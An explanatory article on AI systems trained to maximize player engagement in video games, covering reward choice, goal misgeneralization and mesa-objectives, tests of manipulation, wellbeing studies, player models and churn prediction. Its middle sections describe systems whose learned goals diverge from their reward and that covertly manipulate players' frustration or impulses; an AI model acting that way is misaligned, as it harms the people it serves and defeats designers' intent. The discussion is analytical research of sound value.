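# What AI systems learn to pursue when they are trained to maximize player engagement

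## Engagement, rewards and learned objectives

Many video games contain software that decides, for each player, how hard a level will be, which opponents appear, when a reward or discount arrives and what a computer-controlled character says. Game companies commonly tune this software to raise engagement, meaning how much people use a product, as measured by time spent, rounds played, messages sent or days on which they return. Some of this software follows a few rules written by a designer, while some learns from the records of past players. Developers of the learning systems choose a number to maximize, and the training process searches for behaviour that maximizes it. That behaviour may benefit the player, the company, both or neither.

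### Why a free game depends on continued play

A customer who buys a game in a shop pays before playing, and what she does afterwards hardly changes the seller's income. *Predicting Customer Lifetime Value in Free-to-Play Games* (Burelli, 2022) explains that free-to-play games cost nothing to install and earn money later, from advertisements and in-game purchases, so every further day of play is another chance to earn. Losing players is also expensive, because finding new ones through marketing typically costs much more than keeping existing ones, as *Understanding Player Engagement and In-Game Purchasing Behavior with Ensemble Learning* (2019) notes.

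The base of paying players can be narrow, as it is at Playtika, which runs the mobile games Bingo Blitz and Slotomania. Playtika's *Form 10-K* for 2025 reports that purchases inside its games brought in 97.7% of revenue, yet only 4.4% of players bought anything on an average day. In the second quarter of 2026, Playtika had 8.0 million daily users, of whom 367,000 paid, and revenue of $1.01 per daily user, or roughly $22 a day for each person who paid. Investors follow usage as well as sales. Roblox's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* lists daily users and hours engaged among its core metrics, alongside revenue.

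Suppose 1,000 people install a free puzzle game on the same day. The table illustrates the standard measures with invented figures.

| Measure | What the studio counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Separate sittings per active player per day | 4 sessions of 3 minutes, so 12 minutes a day |
| Retention | Share of the 1,000 who play on a given later day | Day 1: 230 (23%); day 7: 40 (4%); day 30: 8 (0.8%) |
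| Churn | Share who, on day 60, have not played for 14 days | 985 (98.5%) |
| Conversion | Share who ever buy something | 30 (3%) |
| Lifetime value | Revenue over 180 days, divided by 1,000 | $900 from purchases and $300 from advertisements, so $1.20 each |

Losses on this scale are common. GameAnalytics' *2026 Mobile & PC Gaming Benchmarks* (2026), which covers 16,262 mobile games, reports median retention in 2025 of just under 4% on day 7 and about 0.7% on day 30, with 12 minutes of play a day. The top 1% of games usually kept more than a quarter of their players to day 7 and had over 94 minutes of play a day.

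Two of the measures, churn and lifetime value, depend on conventions. Players don't cancel a free game when they quit, so the studio has to choose how many days of inactivity count as churn. Some players come back after that point, and *Understanding Player Engagement and In-Game Purchasing Behavior with Ensemble Learning* labels them false churners. It uses "purchase churn" for people who stop paying, whether or not they stop playing. Burelli starts from a definition of lifetime value as the present value of all future cash flows from a customer, minus the costs that customer causes, but some forecasting models skip the discounting and many stop at a fixed horizon, as the table does. Studios use lifetime value to limit how much they spend on advertising for each new player. At a lifetime value of $1.20 per player, a studio that pays $1.50 for each installation loses money.

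Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the designers want. It is an imperfect proxy even for revenue, since Burelli cites marketing research in which keeping certain groups of customers longer brought in no more money. Whether engagement tracks players' interests is a separate question.

### Four ways to optimize

When a player has just failed the same puzzle level five times, the studio could remove a few obstacles, offer a hint, sell her a power-up or do nothing. A studio that wants to raise engagement can choose among these options in broadly four ways.

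The oldest approach is a hand-written rule. Tripathi and Kapralos (2026), in *AI-Enabled Serious Games*, give an example in the style of early teaching software: if accuracy drops below 70%, slow the presentation by 20%. An equivalent rule in a game might be "after five failures, remove two obstacles". Such a rule reacts only to situations that its designer foresaw, and anyone who can read the code can see what it does.

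In the next method, the studio uses a player model, a statistical description built from the records of earlier players, to estimate how likely a player is to leave, and then chooses an action based on that estimate. *Rapid Prediction of Player Retention in Free-to-Play Mobile Games* (2016) proposed using early play both to spot people about to quit and to pick out long-term players for targeted selling. But a good forecast of who will leave doesn't show how much an action would help. Suppose the model gives Ann an 80% chance of leaving and Ben a 40% chance, and an easier level would lower Ann's to 78% and Ben's to 25%. A studio that helps the player most at risk would choose Ann and lower her chance of leaving by two percentage points, when the same help would have lowered Ben's by fifteen. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, therefore ask evaluators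 to judge the player model separately from the effect of acting on it.

An A/B test measures the effect directly. The studio gives different versions to randomly chosen groups, for instance 10,000 players with the obstacles and 10,000 without, and compares the results. A bandit is a variant that shifts traffic towards the better version while the experiment is still running. Suppose it splits the first 4,000 players evenly and then sends 90% of the remaining 16,000 to the version that is ahead. If that version really is better, 3,600 people get the worse one instead of 10,000. However, daily updates can't depend on whether each new player comes back a month later, so operators tend to use a faster measure, such as session length or next-day return, which may favour a different version.

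Reinforcement learning goes further and learns a whole policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Tripathi and Kapralos describe the cycle: the program receives the current state (recent performance, the task at hand), selects an action, gets a reward in the form of a number, and over many trials shifts towards the actions that raise the total. In the usual formulation, training maximizes the expected value of

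r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose the reward is minutes played. Easing the level yields 12 minutes today and 6 tomorrow, because the game has become dull; leaving it alone yields 9 today and 11 tomorrow. With γ = 0 only today matters, and easing wins by 12 to 9. With γ = 0.9 the totals are 17.4 for easing and 18.9 for leaving it alone, so the policy leaves the level alone. The switch comes at γ = 0.6. Nobody on the team need have taken a view on secret help for players; a technical setting decided it.

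A reward can also measure the wrong thing. Tripathi and Kapralos, who write about games for training, warn that a policy rewarded for time on task may learn to offer easy, absorbing material instead of the harder material that people learn from.

Studios can combine these methods, and the differences between them matter less than one might expect. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, observe that a company that keeps retraining and adjusting a simple short-term predictor may push it towards whatever long-term strategy earns most. The same reasoning applies to hand-written rules. If a team tests fifty versions of its five-failures rule and keeps the one with the best retention, it has optimized the rule for retention, even though the rule involves no machine learning.

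### Reward, behaviour and internal goal

People who say that a system "is out to" keep players hooked may mean that its makers wrote a reward for continued play, that its choices promote continued play, or that it represents continued play as a goal and uses that goal to choose actions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) has a term for each. The base objective is the criterion used in training. The behavioural objective is the one that the system's behaviour appears to optimize. The mesa-objective is the one that the trained system itself uses when it searches among possible actions, and it exists only if the system carries out such a search.

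"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a bottle cap to distinguish systems that optimize from systems that were optimized. A cap keeps water in a bottle, and one could describe it as maximizing the water retained, but it doesn't search for ways to do this. The person who designed it did the searching. A policy that makes levels easier may likewise be a set of responses that training selected because they increased playing time.

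A trained system's learned objective is what its choices in fact promote, inferred from its behaviour, and it can also differ from the reward. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same score in these mazes, and only a maze with blue doors and other red objects would show which the agent had learned. The same thing could happen in a puzzle game where the reward is minutes played. Suppose that during training, every change that raised minutes also raised the number of levels completed. The resulting policy's behaviour fits both objectives until it meets players who quit once they have finished everything. If it keeps making levels easier for them while their minutes fall, its learned objective is level completion.

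Researchers have produced this kind of split in small simulated worlds. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a mouse in a maze earns its reward for reaching cheese. When the cheese sits in the corner, a mouse seeking the corner earns the same reward as one seeking the cheese. The experimenters then moved the cheese and scored the mouse twice, once for finding the cheese and once for reaching the corner. Where training had failed, the mouse failed to find the cheese but still navigated competently to the corner. Without the second score, a mouse with the wrong goal would look the same as a mouse that was lost. Similarly, an auditor who finds that a game's system stops raising retention among new players can't tell from that alone whether the system is pursuing a different goal or just performing badly. Predicting such results is harder. *Understanding Goal Generalisation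 in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as an open problem even for toy agents trained to pursue one object, or two objects in succession.

Observing a system's behaviour is not enough to show that it has a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that no established method for attributing goals exists. Behaviour is insufficient evidence, they argue, because a system may have a goal but lack the skill to reach it, and because systems with different internal goals may act alike. In their study, a language model moved through grid mazes towards a marked square. One version of the maze also contained a key that opened nothing. The model reached the square in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. An observer who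 saw only the wasted moves might conclude that the model was collecting keys. The researchers therefore also trained probes, small models that read information out of a network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the maze and some of the model's upcoming moves. This is better evidence than behaviour alone, but a map that includes the destination does not prove that the network holds the destination as a goal.

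Most of the evidence from games consists of test results, retention figures and records of which players received which treatment. This evidence concerns what a system's choices promote and does not establish that the system has an internal goal. The exception is software written as an explicit search, such as a program that scores every possible pairing of opponents by predicted retention and picks the highest. Anyone with access to the code can read the goal there. The distinction may matter little to players, since a system without an internal goal can keep someone playing until two in the morning as well as one that plans. It matters for prediction, because a system that searches for ways to raise retention may find new ones when circumstances change, while a fixed set of responses will not.

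### Four tests of manipulation

A system can raise engagement by being fun, which few people would object to, or by manipulating players. To separate the two, Carroll and colleagues sort the many existing definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A game that secretly makes a level easier for a player who keeps failing is a good test case, because reasonable people disagree about whether it is manipulative.

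A system has an incentive to influence the player if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. One way to check for this is to draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's action, through the player's state of mind, to the reward. If the system is rewarded when the player returns the next day, such a path exists, because an easier level makes the player less frustrated and therefore more likely to return. The system may still not act on the incentive, since training may have been too short or the data too thin. A longer horizon gives the system more opportunity to influence the player. A long series of recommendations might make someone addicted, although, as Carroll and colleagues point out, no single one can.

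They say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, a definition that makes no claim about minds. They concede that researchers have not agreed how to measure this. One approach they discuss is to change the consequences and see whether the policy adapts. If easing levels stopped bringing players back, and a learning system then stopped easing them, it would look as if the system had been doing so to retain players. The typed-in rule about five failures would keep easing levels, and any intent behind it belongs to the designer.

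Covertness is the degree to which the player is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Secretly easing a level is covert. A note in the settings menu that difficulty adapts makes it less so, but a player may read the note and still not notice when the difficulty changes or know that the aim is to bring her back tomorrow. Carroll and colleagues doubt there is a general answer to which of these things she must know. They think manipulation probably requires covertness, because someone who knows about the influence and meaningfully agrees to it has been persuaded. Developers can ask players for this agreement, and Luo and colleagues point to research on systems that present difficulty adjustment as a choice.

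Harm is the hardest of the four to settle. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues cite, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Making a level easier helps a player who wants to see the next part of the story and was about to give up in annoyance. It may harm a player who would have beaten the level unaided on the seventh try and been proud of it, or one who would have put the phone down and gone to sleep. The system's action is identical in each case, and all three players count as successes in a retention figure. Treating every intentional influence as manipulation would avoid these comparisons, but it would also classify as manipulative a tutoring program that orders its exercises so that pupils learn more.

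Whether the eased level counts as manipulation depends on how many of the tests a case must meet, which Carroll and colleagues do not specify. If manipulation requires harm, the player who got her story was not manipulated. Another definition they quote requires only intentional, covert influence that exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making. If frustration after five failures is such a weakness, she was manipulated, even though she had a better evening as a result.

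## Choosing what the system is rewarded for

A team building such a system must first choose which number it will maximize. For the player stuck on a puzzle level, that could be how long she plays today, how many rounds she starts, whether she returns tomorrow or in a month, how much she spends, how satisfied she says she is, or how much she improves. Each measure rewards different behaviour and leaves something out.

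| Measure | What raises it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Session length | Absorbing levels, but also a lack of natural places to stop | Whether she comes back, and whether she meant to stop earlier |
| Rounds played | Short rounds and a prompt to start another | The quality of each round; cutting one level into two doubles the count |
| Next-day return | A reason to open the game tomorrow, such as a daily bonus | Everything after tomorrow; a ten-second visit counts as much as an hour |
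| Thirty-day return | Lasting interest or lasting habit | Which of the two it was, and most of what happened in between |
| Spending | Purchases, mostly by a small minority | Players who never pay, and whether buyers can afford it, including people with gambling problems who buy loot boxes (paid items whose contents are decided by chance) |
| Stated satisfaction | Good answers to a survey | People who ignore surveys or have already left, and regret that comes later |
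| Skill gained | Better results on later attempts than on early ones | Whether she enjoyed improving, or only wanted to relax |

The slower measures tend to be closer to what a studio wants, but they arrive late and are noisy. At the median thirty-day return rate of about 0.7%, about 70 of 10,000 new players return. A change that improved the rate by a tenth would raise that to about 77, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 8 in either direction.

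### A worked example

Suppose design A keeps people playing for 90 minutes a day, and they have a 40% chance of returning the next day. Design B keeps them playing for 50 minutes a day, and they have a 70% chance of returning. For simplicity, assume that anyone who misses a day never comes back.

A system rewarded for minutes per day picks A. One rewarded for next-day return picks B. To compare total minutes, multiply the daily figure by the expected number of days played, which is 1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … = 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67 days, for A and 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.33 days, for B:

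- A: 90 / (1 − 0.4) = 150 minutes
- B: 50 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 167 minutes

So total minutes favour B, although a discount factor γ below roughly 0.93 would hand the choice back to A.

None of these figures measures regret. If players of A later wish they had skipped 10 of their 90 minutes, and players of B wish they had skipped 20 of their 50, then A provides 133 minutes that players don't regret and B provides 100. If the regretted minutes are instead 45 in A and 5 in B, the totals are 75 and 150, but the studio's logs would be the same.

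### When a longer session is worth less

This kind of regret is hard to explain with the usual models of users, which treat what people do as evidence of what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) drop that assumption and model each user as two decision-makers. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, while a considered self looks ahead and holds the preferences that count as the user's own. They wrote about feeds of posts and videos, but the model also fits rounds of a puzzle game.

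After each round, the impulsive self wants another with probability p. If it does, the player starts the next round without thinking about it, and only otherwise does her considered self get to decide. The considered self stays interested after each round with probability q. While it is interested, a round is worth v on average, and after that further rounds are worth nothing. Every round also costs W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. If she plays at all, the expected length of her session in rounds, T, and its expected value to her considered self, S, are

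T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the rounds she wants to play and the second covers the rounds she plays after she has had enough. When S would be negative, she foresees this and doesn't open the game.

In this example, v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and the studio can vary only p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the moreishness of the content.

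| p | Rounds per session | Value to the player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

A studio that tracks session length would count every step down to the fifth row as an improvement, and then its players would abruptly quit. This pattern doesn't depend on the numbers chosen here. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, sessions are longest exactly where the player gets no value.

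Suppose the studio instead makes the game interesting for longer, so that q rises from 0.9 to 0.95 while p stays at zero. Sessions again average 20 rounds, but they are now worth 20 to the player. The studio can't use average session length to tell this improvement from the change that left her with nothing.

Moreishness can benefit the player in the model, because the features that make people want another round may also make each round better. If v = 2 + p, for example, the player does best when p is about 0.68, which gives a session of 12 rounds worth 14.7 to her. As p rises further, sessions lengthen to nearly 30 rounds and their value falls back to zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the player's benefit only up to about 12 rounds.

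The studio in this model tries to make its users happy but fails because it infers their preferences from their behaviour, so removing the profit motive would not solve the problem. Return rates are somewhat more informative than session length, since the player's considered self decides whether to open the game. But she returns whether a session is worth 1 or 10, and in a real game a daily bonus may also appeal to her impulsive self.

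Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes that when a player's plan conflicts with what they do in the moment, the plan is right. This assumption is open to objection, because someone who planned to study all evening and had a lovely time playing instead may have made a bad plan. A studio that wanted to apply the model would have to ask its players which evenings they regret.

### Asking people what they want

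Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked Twitter users such a question. At the time, Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether a user would reply, repost, linger and so on. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants went through both sets in a random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

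Readers liked the engagement ranking's choices only slightly more than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological list by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets the ranking selected were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. The researchers had expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention and pleasant feelings should bring people back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger.

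Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each reader's roughly twenty tweets by what the reader had said about them. The new list was less angry and less hostile, but largely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Rewarding stated satisfaction can go wrong in a similar way in a game, where a matchmaking system trained on surveys might learn to supply opponents who lose.

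The audit covered social media at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than American Twitter users in general. A puzzle game has no political anger to amplify, so we can't infer much about games from the size of the gap. The method would transfer more easily, since a studio could show players both the levels its system would pick and the levels in their ordinary order, and ask which they prefer.

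The developer would also have to decide when to ask players about a session. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that chatbot makers rely too much on approval given in the moment, and propose rewarding delayed outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals. They acknowledge that delayed outcomes are sparse and noisy, and that training tends to favour whatever signal is plentiful. A game developer could similarly wait until morning to ask about the previous night's session, but fewer people will answer then.

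### Playing time and wellbeing

If more play reliably made people happier, or reliably made them unhappier, a studio could tell whether rewarding a system for minutes played helps or harms players. Players' estimates of their hours are inaccurate, so several research teams have obtained logs from publishers and combined them with surveys. *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021) did this for one Electronic Arts game and one Nintendo game, and found a small positive relation between time played and mood. This could be because play improves mood or because happier people play more.

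A larger study, *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022), combined six weeks of logs from seven publishers with three rounds of surveys, for 38,935 players. It tested whether people who played more than their own usual amount in one fortnight felt better or worse than usual in the next. An extra hour a day was associated with an estimated rise of about 0.03 points on a 13-point mood scale (95% interval −0.09 to 0.16) and an estimated fall of 0.04 points on an 11-point life satisfaction scale. The researchers calculated that the average player would have to play ten more hours a day to notice any change in mood.

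The study's sample is a weakness. For every game, 3% or fewer of the invited players responded, and many dropped out between surveys. The dropouts had reported lower life satisfaction than those who stayed. More play appeared to improve mood when Vuorre and colleagues assumed that the dropouts felt worse than the model predicted, and to worsen mood when they assumed that the dropouts felt better.

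Later work has covered more games per player, with similar results. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) used logs covering 150 Nintendo games for 703 American adults. Hours played did not predict wellbeing over any of the periods examined, which ranged from the hour before the survey to the year before it. However, the sample played these games for only 1.4 hours a week on average, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful effect.

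A system rewarded for minutes played gets the same reward for late-night play as for daytime play. *Open Play*, by Ballou, Földes and colleagues, combines Nintendo, Steam and Xbox logs for about 2,000 people with repeated surveys. *Late-Night Gaming and Sleep in Adults* (Földes, 2026) used data on 1,578 of them to study play between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. Each additional ten minutes of late-night play per day was associated with a rise of about 0.9 percentage points in the chance of reporting poor sleep quality, but not with meaningfully shorter sleep, more daytime sleepiness or lower wellbeing.

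People's reasons for playing seem to matter more to their wellbeing than how long they play. In the 2022 study, a one-point rise in intrinsic motivation, meaning play for its own sake, preceded a 0.18-point rise in life satisfaction. Feeling pressured to play preceded a fall in life satisfaction, though the intervals for that result included zero. In the 2025 study, players who thought gaming supported the rest of their lives reported higher wellbeing, however much they played, but this may be because unhappy people judge their hobbies more harshly.

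These findings are good evidence against the idea that time spent on games harms the typical adult player. They are weaker evidence about a system that adds time on purpose, for two reasons. First, an average can conceal harm to a minority. If 19 players in 20 gain 0.05 points each and the twentieth loses 0.95, the average effect is zero, and the twentieth may be especially responsive to a system that treats players individually. Second, these studies observed people whose hours varied for ordinary reasons, such as a holiday or a busy week at work. Extra hours might affect people differently when they come from software tuned to keep them from stopping, and none of these studies tested that.

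### Do people play what they enjoy?

A studio might object that people play what they enjoy and stop when they don't, so playing time and return visits are better evidence of what players want than any survey. This objection has some merit. Players lose nothing by quitting a free game, and most new players soon quit, so enjoyment very likely has some effect on who stays.

Ballou, Földes and colleagues (2026), in *All BANG, little buck*, tested something close to this claim. According to self-determination theory in psychology, people are drawn to activities in which they feel free, capable and connected to others, so a session that provides more of this should lead to more play. In the first of two studies, 555 American players filled in daily surveys for a month while the researchers logged their play on several platforms. Within the precision of the study, players were no more likely to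 play in the 24 hours after a session that was more satisfying than their own average.

The second study used 101,602 sessions of *PowerWash Simulator*, a game about cleaning things with a pressure washer, in which players responded to prompts during play by rating how free and how competent they felt. Going from the bottom of the scale to the top was associated with a session only 5.9 minutes longer, and the uncertainty interval included zero. The same change was associated with the next session starting 3.7 hours sooner. Since a player's ratings typically differed by less than one point between sessions on the ten-point scale, an unusually good session would predict about half a minute of extra play.

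Feeling free and capable is not quite the same as enjoyment, and everyone in the second study had already chosen the game, so people may still choose between games by enjoyment. But the results are evidence against treating small differences in playing time within a game as differences in how good it was. This weakens the studio's reply, because A/B tests and learning systems optimize exactly these small differences. Habit, free time and the game's cues may explain more of those differences, and Ballou and colleagues suggest that future research examine these factors.

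### Rewarding improvement

Player skill is a different target, which a game can measure without a survey. *PlayCraft* (Cheng, November 2026) describes a system that redesigns games so that practice improves players' results. An AI agent plays a game from the screen for ten one-minute attempts, using the same controls as a person. It remembers earlier attempts and writes a report after each one. A second agent reads the reports and changes the game's code, aiming for beginners to achieve 10–30% of an expert's result and intermediate players 50–70%. The cycle runs three times.

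Cheng's main measure is learning gain, which is a player's average score on attempts 8–10 minus their average on attempts 1–3. Each score is a percentage of the best score observed in that version of the game. A player who averages 30% on the early attempts and 55% on the later ones has a gain of 25 percentage points.

Fresh AI players then tried the original and revised versions of ten games, including *Breakout*, *Snake* and several new 3D games. The average gain rose from 17.5 points to 31.5 for the mid-strength player and from 12.4 to 34.3 for the strongest, but only from 11.0 to 13.7 for the weakest. In the revised *Breakout*, bricks took several hits to break, and stronger players learned to open a column and send the ball through it to clear more bricks.

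The system failed on *Robotic Arm*, a game about moving cans with a mechanical gripper. The agent's first revision made the wrist sway under load and varied where the cans started. This made the game harder without making practice more useful. Players kept fumbling even after they had learned what to do, and the mid-strength player's gain fell from 48.4 points to 16.1.

A game can also raise learning gain by making early attempts worse. Something similar happened in *Archery Hunting*. In two versions produced by other methods, players completed the hunt almost from the start, and later practice mainly refined their aim. In PlayCraft's version, targets retreated behind cover and early hunts often ended incomplete, which left more room for improvement. The harder start may make the game better, or it may make many people quit after three attempts. The score is the same either way, so a studio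 that used learning gain as a reward would need to check how many beginners give up, or include a limit on that number in the reward.

Cheng tested only AI players and says their resemblance to human learners is unverified. He also values mastery because he expects it to make people play more, so he is treating improvement as another proxy for engagement. The *PowerWash Simulator* data give some reason to doubt that expectation, since players who felt more free and competent than usual played only slightly longer. A studio that rewarded its system for players' improvement might make them more skilful without making them play more.

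## Predicting player types, departures and spending

The same event or discount will raise a metric for some players and lower it for others, whichever metric the studio rewards, so a system that treats players individually needs a player model. Some models are designed to describe what a player enjoys, while others only predict when they will leave or how much they will spend.

### From types to traits

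The best-known typology of players came out of a debate among about 30 veterans of a British MUD, a text-based virtual world for many players at once. From November 1989 to May 1990, they argued about what people wanted from the game. Richard Bartle, the game's senior administrator, summarized the debate and later built on it in *Hearts, Clubs, Diamonds, Spades* (1996), which describes four types of player. Achievers want points and levels, explorers want to learn how the world works, socialisers come for the company, and killers enjoy imposing themselves on other players, mostly by attacking them. Bartle observed that people drift between all four styles, but he believed that many, if not most, have a main style and adopt the others only to serve it. For example, an achiever might chat to someone to find out where the treasure is.

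Yee (2005), in *Motivations of Play in MMORPGs*, tested this idea by putting 40 questions to 3,000 players of online role-playing games. Yee grouped the questions that players tended to answer alike and found ten motivations in three broad groups: achievement, social life and immersion. The correlations between the groups were below 0.1, so how much a player cares about achievement barely predicts how much she cares about company. If most people had one dominant motive that crowded out the rest, high scores on one motive would have gone with low scores on the others. Bartle's explorers split into people who like working out the game's rules and people who like discovering places. His killers overlapped with his achievers, since players who enjoyed competing with others and annoying them also tended to want to advance.

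Yee concedes that the motivations a survey finds depend on the questions it contains. His larger survey of 30,000 players, *The Demographics, Motivations, and Derived Experiences of Users* (2006), produced five factors instead of three groups. A later typology, BrainHex, proposed seven types, but its questionnaire could distinguish only three, as Tondello, Arrambide and colleagues recount in *I Don't Fit into a Single Type* (2019). They replaced types with traits, and used answers from 332 people to build a 25-question scale that scores each player on aesthetics, story, goals, company and challenge. Quantic Foundry's *Gamer Motivation Model Reference* (2019) also treats motivations as spectrums, and counts a low score as a preference in its own right. A system that uses traits can distinguish a competitive player who loves company from one who avoids it, a difference it would lose if it labelled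 both "achiever".

### Finding groups in play logs

A studio can't survey millions of players, but it can record what they do. In *Player Modeling using Self-Organization in Tomb Raider* (2009), Drachen, Canossa and Yannakakis looked for groups of similar players in the logs of *Tomb Raider: Underworld*, an action game about climbing, jumping and solving puzzles. They had records of 25,240 players and used the 1,365 who had finished the game. They described each player with six numbers: completion time, total deaths, requests for help with puzzles, and the shares of deaths due to enemies, falls and hazards such as fire.

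They then trained a self-organizing map, which needs no list of player types in advance. The map was a grid of 5,000 cells, each holding six numbers. For each player, the training procedure finds the cell whose numbers are closest to the player's and shifts the numbers in that cell and its neighbours towards hers. After many passes, players with similar records sit close together on the grid, and the analysts look for crowded regions with sparse borders between them.

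| Group | Players | Typical record |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans | 122 | Very few deaths, mainly from hazards; fast |
| Solvers | 270 | Frequent deaths, mainly from falls; slow; almost no requests for help |
| Pacifists | 641 | Deaths mainly from enemies; faster than average; few requests for help |
| Runners | 245 | Frequent deaths, mainly from enemies and hazards; very fast |
| Unassigned | 87 | On the borders between groups |

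The number of groups was partly the analysts' choice. One preliminary method pointed to three or four, and another gave three, four or five depending on the cut-off they chose. The names also imply motives that the logs don't record, since players labelled "Pacifists" may dislike fighting or may just be bad at it.

Nearly 95% of the logged players had not finished the game, so the groups leave out most of the people a studio worried about churn would want to understand. Drachen and colleagues proposed using the types to adjust the difficulty of jumps or the availability of help during play. Such a system would have to recognize a player's type long before the player had a completion time.

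### How a churn predictor works

A model can predict which players will quit without data on why they play. *Churn Prediction in Mobile Social Games* (Periáñez, Saas and colleagues, 2017) describes a model built for the biggest spenders in *Age of Ishtaria*, a Japanese role-playing game for phones. Its inputs included time played per day, sessions, purchases, days since the last purchase and the player's level. Another input compared the player's recent number of actions with their long-run average to detect a decline. The researchers chose measures that exist in most games so that studios could reuse the model in other games.

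Training the model also requires labeling which past players left. Periáñez and colleagues counted a player as gone after 10 consecutive days without connecting. They checked this choice against sales and found that purchases by big spenders who returned after such a gap made up only 1.4% of the group's revenue.

Training is complicated by players who haven't left yet, because nobody knows how long they will stay. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study life expectancy, handles this by updating the share of players who remain each time someone leaves:

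S(tⱼ) = S(tⱼ₋₁) × (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ)

Here S is the share still playing, dⱼ is the number who leave at time tⱼ, and nⱼ is the number under observation just before tⱼ. Suppose 100 players start and 20 leave on day 10, so S = 0.8. Of the remaining 80, 40 joined only 15 days ago, so their records end at day 15. On day 20, 10 of the other 40 leave, and S = 0.8 × (1 − 10/40) = 0.6. Counting the 40 recent players as still playing on day 20 would have given 0.7, and excluding them from the start would have given 0.5.

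Periáñez and colleagues used decision trees to apply this method to 2,500 big spenders. A tree repeatedly splits players into two groups by one input, such as whether they play more than an hour a day, using the split that makes the groups' survival differ most. A small change in the data can change a single tree a lot, so the researchers combined many trees.

The score is a curve showing each player's chance of still playing on each future day. The researchers use the median survival time, when that chance falls to 50%, as a threshold for marking players as at risk. The score needs regular updating. *A Rolling-Window Framework for Churn Prediction and Behavioral Driver Identification* (2026), a paper on pay-per-use services, criticizes the common practice of giving each customer a single record.

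Setting the threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept. *Churn prediction for high-value players in casual social games* (Runge, Gao and colleagues, 2014) predicted departures from two games by the Berlin studio Wooga. In one of them, *Monster World*, 352 of the 7,709 high-value players left, according to Game Developer's *Churn prediction and prevention in high value players*. A model that predicted nobody would leave would have been right about more than 95% of these players. Suppose a better model flags 80% of the leavers and only 10% of the stayers. It would flag 282 players who are leaving and 736 who are not, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong.

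Runge and colleagues tested whether acting on these predictions keeps players from leaving. They randomly divided the players of one game into three groups. In the first, high-value players were eligible for free game currency if the model predicted that they would leave. In the second, high-value players were eligible once they had been inactive for 14 days. The third group received nothing. Players emailed before they left were about five times as likely to click on the email as those emailed afterwards. But 11.4% of the early-gift group and 11.1% of the late-gift group left, compared with 10.3% of the group that received nothing, and chance could easily explain differences of this size (p = 0.41 and 0.57).

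The Game Developer article, whose author sells predictions, argues that early gifts cut new departures by 30%. It bases this on churn in the early-gift group rising by a smaller percentage from a higher starting point, but the p-values don't support that conclusion. Runge and colleagues concluded that a studio would have to change the play experience to keep such players. Tampere University describes a mobile game study in which personalized notifications substantially raised retention, so other messages may do better than currency.

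### Targeting the players an action would change

The player most likely to leave may not be the one help would affect most, as the example of Ann and Ben showed. An action can also drive players away, as in these invented figures for four groups of 1,000 players.

| Group | Would leave without a gift | Would leave with a gift | Players kept by 1,000 gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers who dislike the game | 90% | 88% | 20 |
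| Players who have almost forgotten it | 70% | 75% | −50 |
| Regulars who are slowing down | 50% | 35% | 150 |
| Daily players | 5% | 4% | 10 |

With 1,000 gifts, a studio keeps 20 players if it targets those most likely to leave, and 150 if it targets those on whom a gift has the largest effect. If it sends 2,000 gifts to the players most likely to leave, it also reaches some who had almost forgotten the game. The message reminds some of them to uninstall it, leaving the studio with 30 fewer players than if it had done nothing.

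The quantity the studio needs, which marketing researchers call lift or uplift, is

effect(x) = P(stays | gift, x) − P(stays | no gift, x)

for players with record x. To estimate it, the studio can run an A/B test and build a model that compares people with similar records in the two groups. *Multi-Treatment Multi-Task Uplift Modeling for Enhancing User Growth* (2024) describes such a model for an online gaming platform. It estimates separately whether a player should get any treatment and which treatment would suit her.

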